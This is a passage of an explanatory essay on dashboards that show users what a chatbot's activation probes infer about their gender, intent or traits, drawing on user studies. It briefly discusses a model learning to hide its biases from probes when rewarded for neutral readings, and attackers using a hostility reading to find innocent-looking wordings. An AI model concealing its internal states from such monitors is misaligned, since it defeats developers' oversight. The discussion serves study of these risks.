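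The researchers then trained a small classifier on these judgments to flag unsupported attributes. It caught 93% of them, though about four in ten of its flags were false alarms. When the language model revised the flagged attributes, the acceptance rate in a small test rose from 58% to above 90%. A dashboard could use a similar filter, but it shouldn't hide every reading that fails. If the chatbot is treating the user as someone learning French, the user most needs to know this when the evidence is poor. The dashboard could show the reading with a note that little in the conversation supports it.

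### Newer displays

As of October 2026, no deployed product appears to show users what a model's activations indicate about their attributes or intent. The closest products work with text. In *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, Schneier quotes a prompt that makes ChatGPT print its summary of a paying user's past chats, including a section called "Helpful User Insights". The summary shows what the system has stored about the user, which may differ from what the model infers while it writes a reply.

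Recent user studies have also worked with text. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that prompts a language model to draw inferences from a user's exported ChatGPT history. From a request for help with a sick-leave note, for example, it might infer with 78% confidence that the user feels pressure to work while ill. Unlike TalkTuner, the tool also shows the messages behind each inference.

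Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They judged 77% accurate and gave an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising. Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones, and let some expire. The sample was small and familiar with AI, and the tool selected half of the inferences for their sensitivity, so these figures don't describe inferences in general.

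In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), researchers revealed to users, in stages, a chatbot's workings, including the psychological profiles it had kept of them. When participants compared excerpts from different conversations, they often began to wonder whether replies they had taken as personal were programmed patterns.

Two studies showed people readings from activations, but the readings described the chatbot rather than the user. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Some of them saw a chart of traits such as empathy and sycophancy, predicted from the model's hidden states. Those who saw it found it helpful (5.98 out of 7), but they were no more confident than the others that they could predict unintended behavior, and they revised their designs no more often. Afterwards they trusted their chatbots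 more than the others did (5.60 compared with 5.13), but this result is fragile because the change in trust during the study didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The same three researchers got better results in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), a randomized study with 246 people. The chart covered six traits, and one version updated with every turn. Participants who saw a chart were better at anticipating and evaluating the chatbot's behavior, by about a third of a standard deviation, and were less overconfident about their predictions. The updating chart helped more than the fixed one, by a similar margin. The improvement may not extend to user attributes, but it shows that people without technical training can learn something from activation readings.

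### Whether to show the readings

Viégas and Wattenberg argue that AI systems should have instruments because most other complicated devices do. The experiences of TalkTuner's users suggest a more specific reason. A woman who gets a less detailed answer than a man would can't tell, because she never sees the answer he would get. If the interface shows a reading of "female" beside the chat and a button to try the alternative, she can at least check whether the answer changes.

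Seeing a reading can also help users change it. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain writes in The Atlantic that once people can measure a model's stereotypes, they can try to insist that it "believe" something different (excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *what ai thinks it knows about you*, 2025).

Critics can reply that a precise-looking number may mislead people more than no number would. The 2025 chatbot study gives this some support, since the chart may have raised trust without improving anything else. The gas gauge comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because a driver eventually finds out whether the tank was empty. A user can compare a gender reading with their own gender, but not with what the model has represented. However, the 2026 study found that a display can reduce overconfidence, and TalkTuner's users often lost trust when they had reason to. Designers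 could also replace the percentages with a few verbal levels until someone has calibrated the probes on real users.

The categories themselves may also be stereotyped. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, reports that participants in a workshop on TalkTuner and similar tools thought some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. A stereotyped reading can be defended as an honest display of how the model sees its users, but only if the stereotype is in the model. When the dashboard reads a woman who has no dresses as a man, the chatbot's next suggestions offer a partial check. If they shift towards menswear, the reading probably reflects the model, and if they don't, the probe may be at fault. Finer categories would help some users, and decoders that answer open questions about hidden states, like the one in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, might eventually remove the need for a fixed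 list.

Workshop participants also worried that models could start hiding their biases under scrutiny. Training is more likely to cause this than the dashboard itself, because a chatbot doesn't normally receive the dashboard's readings. If developers reward a model for neutral readings, it may keep the bias in a form the probe misses. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the readings out of training.

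Profiling is a more serious problem because a dashboard collects scattered numbers into a record that a company could store or sell. Zittrain, quoted by Weaver, imagines a car dealer's chatbot that works out how much a customer is ready to spend. Monteiro and colleagues found that people were fairly comfortable with the AI platform using inferences about them (3.75 out of 5), but much less so with advertisers (2.58) or outside tools that act on the user's behalf (2.34) doing so. A company can already profile users without probes by giving their conversations to a language model, so hiding the readings from users would protect them very little. A product could compute the readings during the chat, delete them when it ends, and not share them with advertisers.

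The controls are harder to justify than the display. Pinning the user's education may also change the model's estimate of their age, and pinning their status to low may shorten a trip the model plans by two days. Users can compare the old and new answers, and an unexpected change may teach them something about the model, but someone who only wants better advice may not notice what else has changed. Typing "I'm a woman" is easier to understand than using a pin, although some models still follow stereotypes after such a statement. The steering experiments suggest that an obvious addition, an "ignore my gender" button, would be difficult to build. Removing one signal often disturbed others, and pushing a model towards "no information" made some of its answers more stereotyped.

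Controls for intent would need even more care. For an ambiguous request like "Can you fix this?", a short list of possible meanings would work as a clarifying question, and the user could click "just the typos". But a control that let users mark themselves as benign would mostly help people with bad intentions, since steering towards "benign" made Llama-3.1-8B refuse fewer harmful requests. Showing the hostility reading without a control would be safer, but attackers could still use it to test which wordings look innocent.
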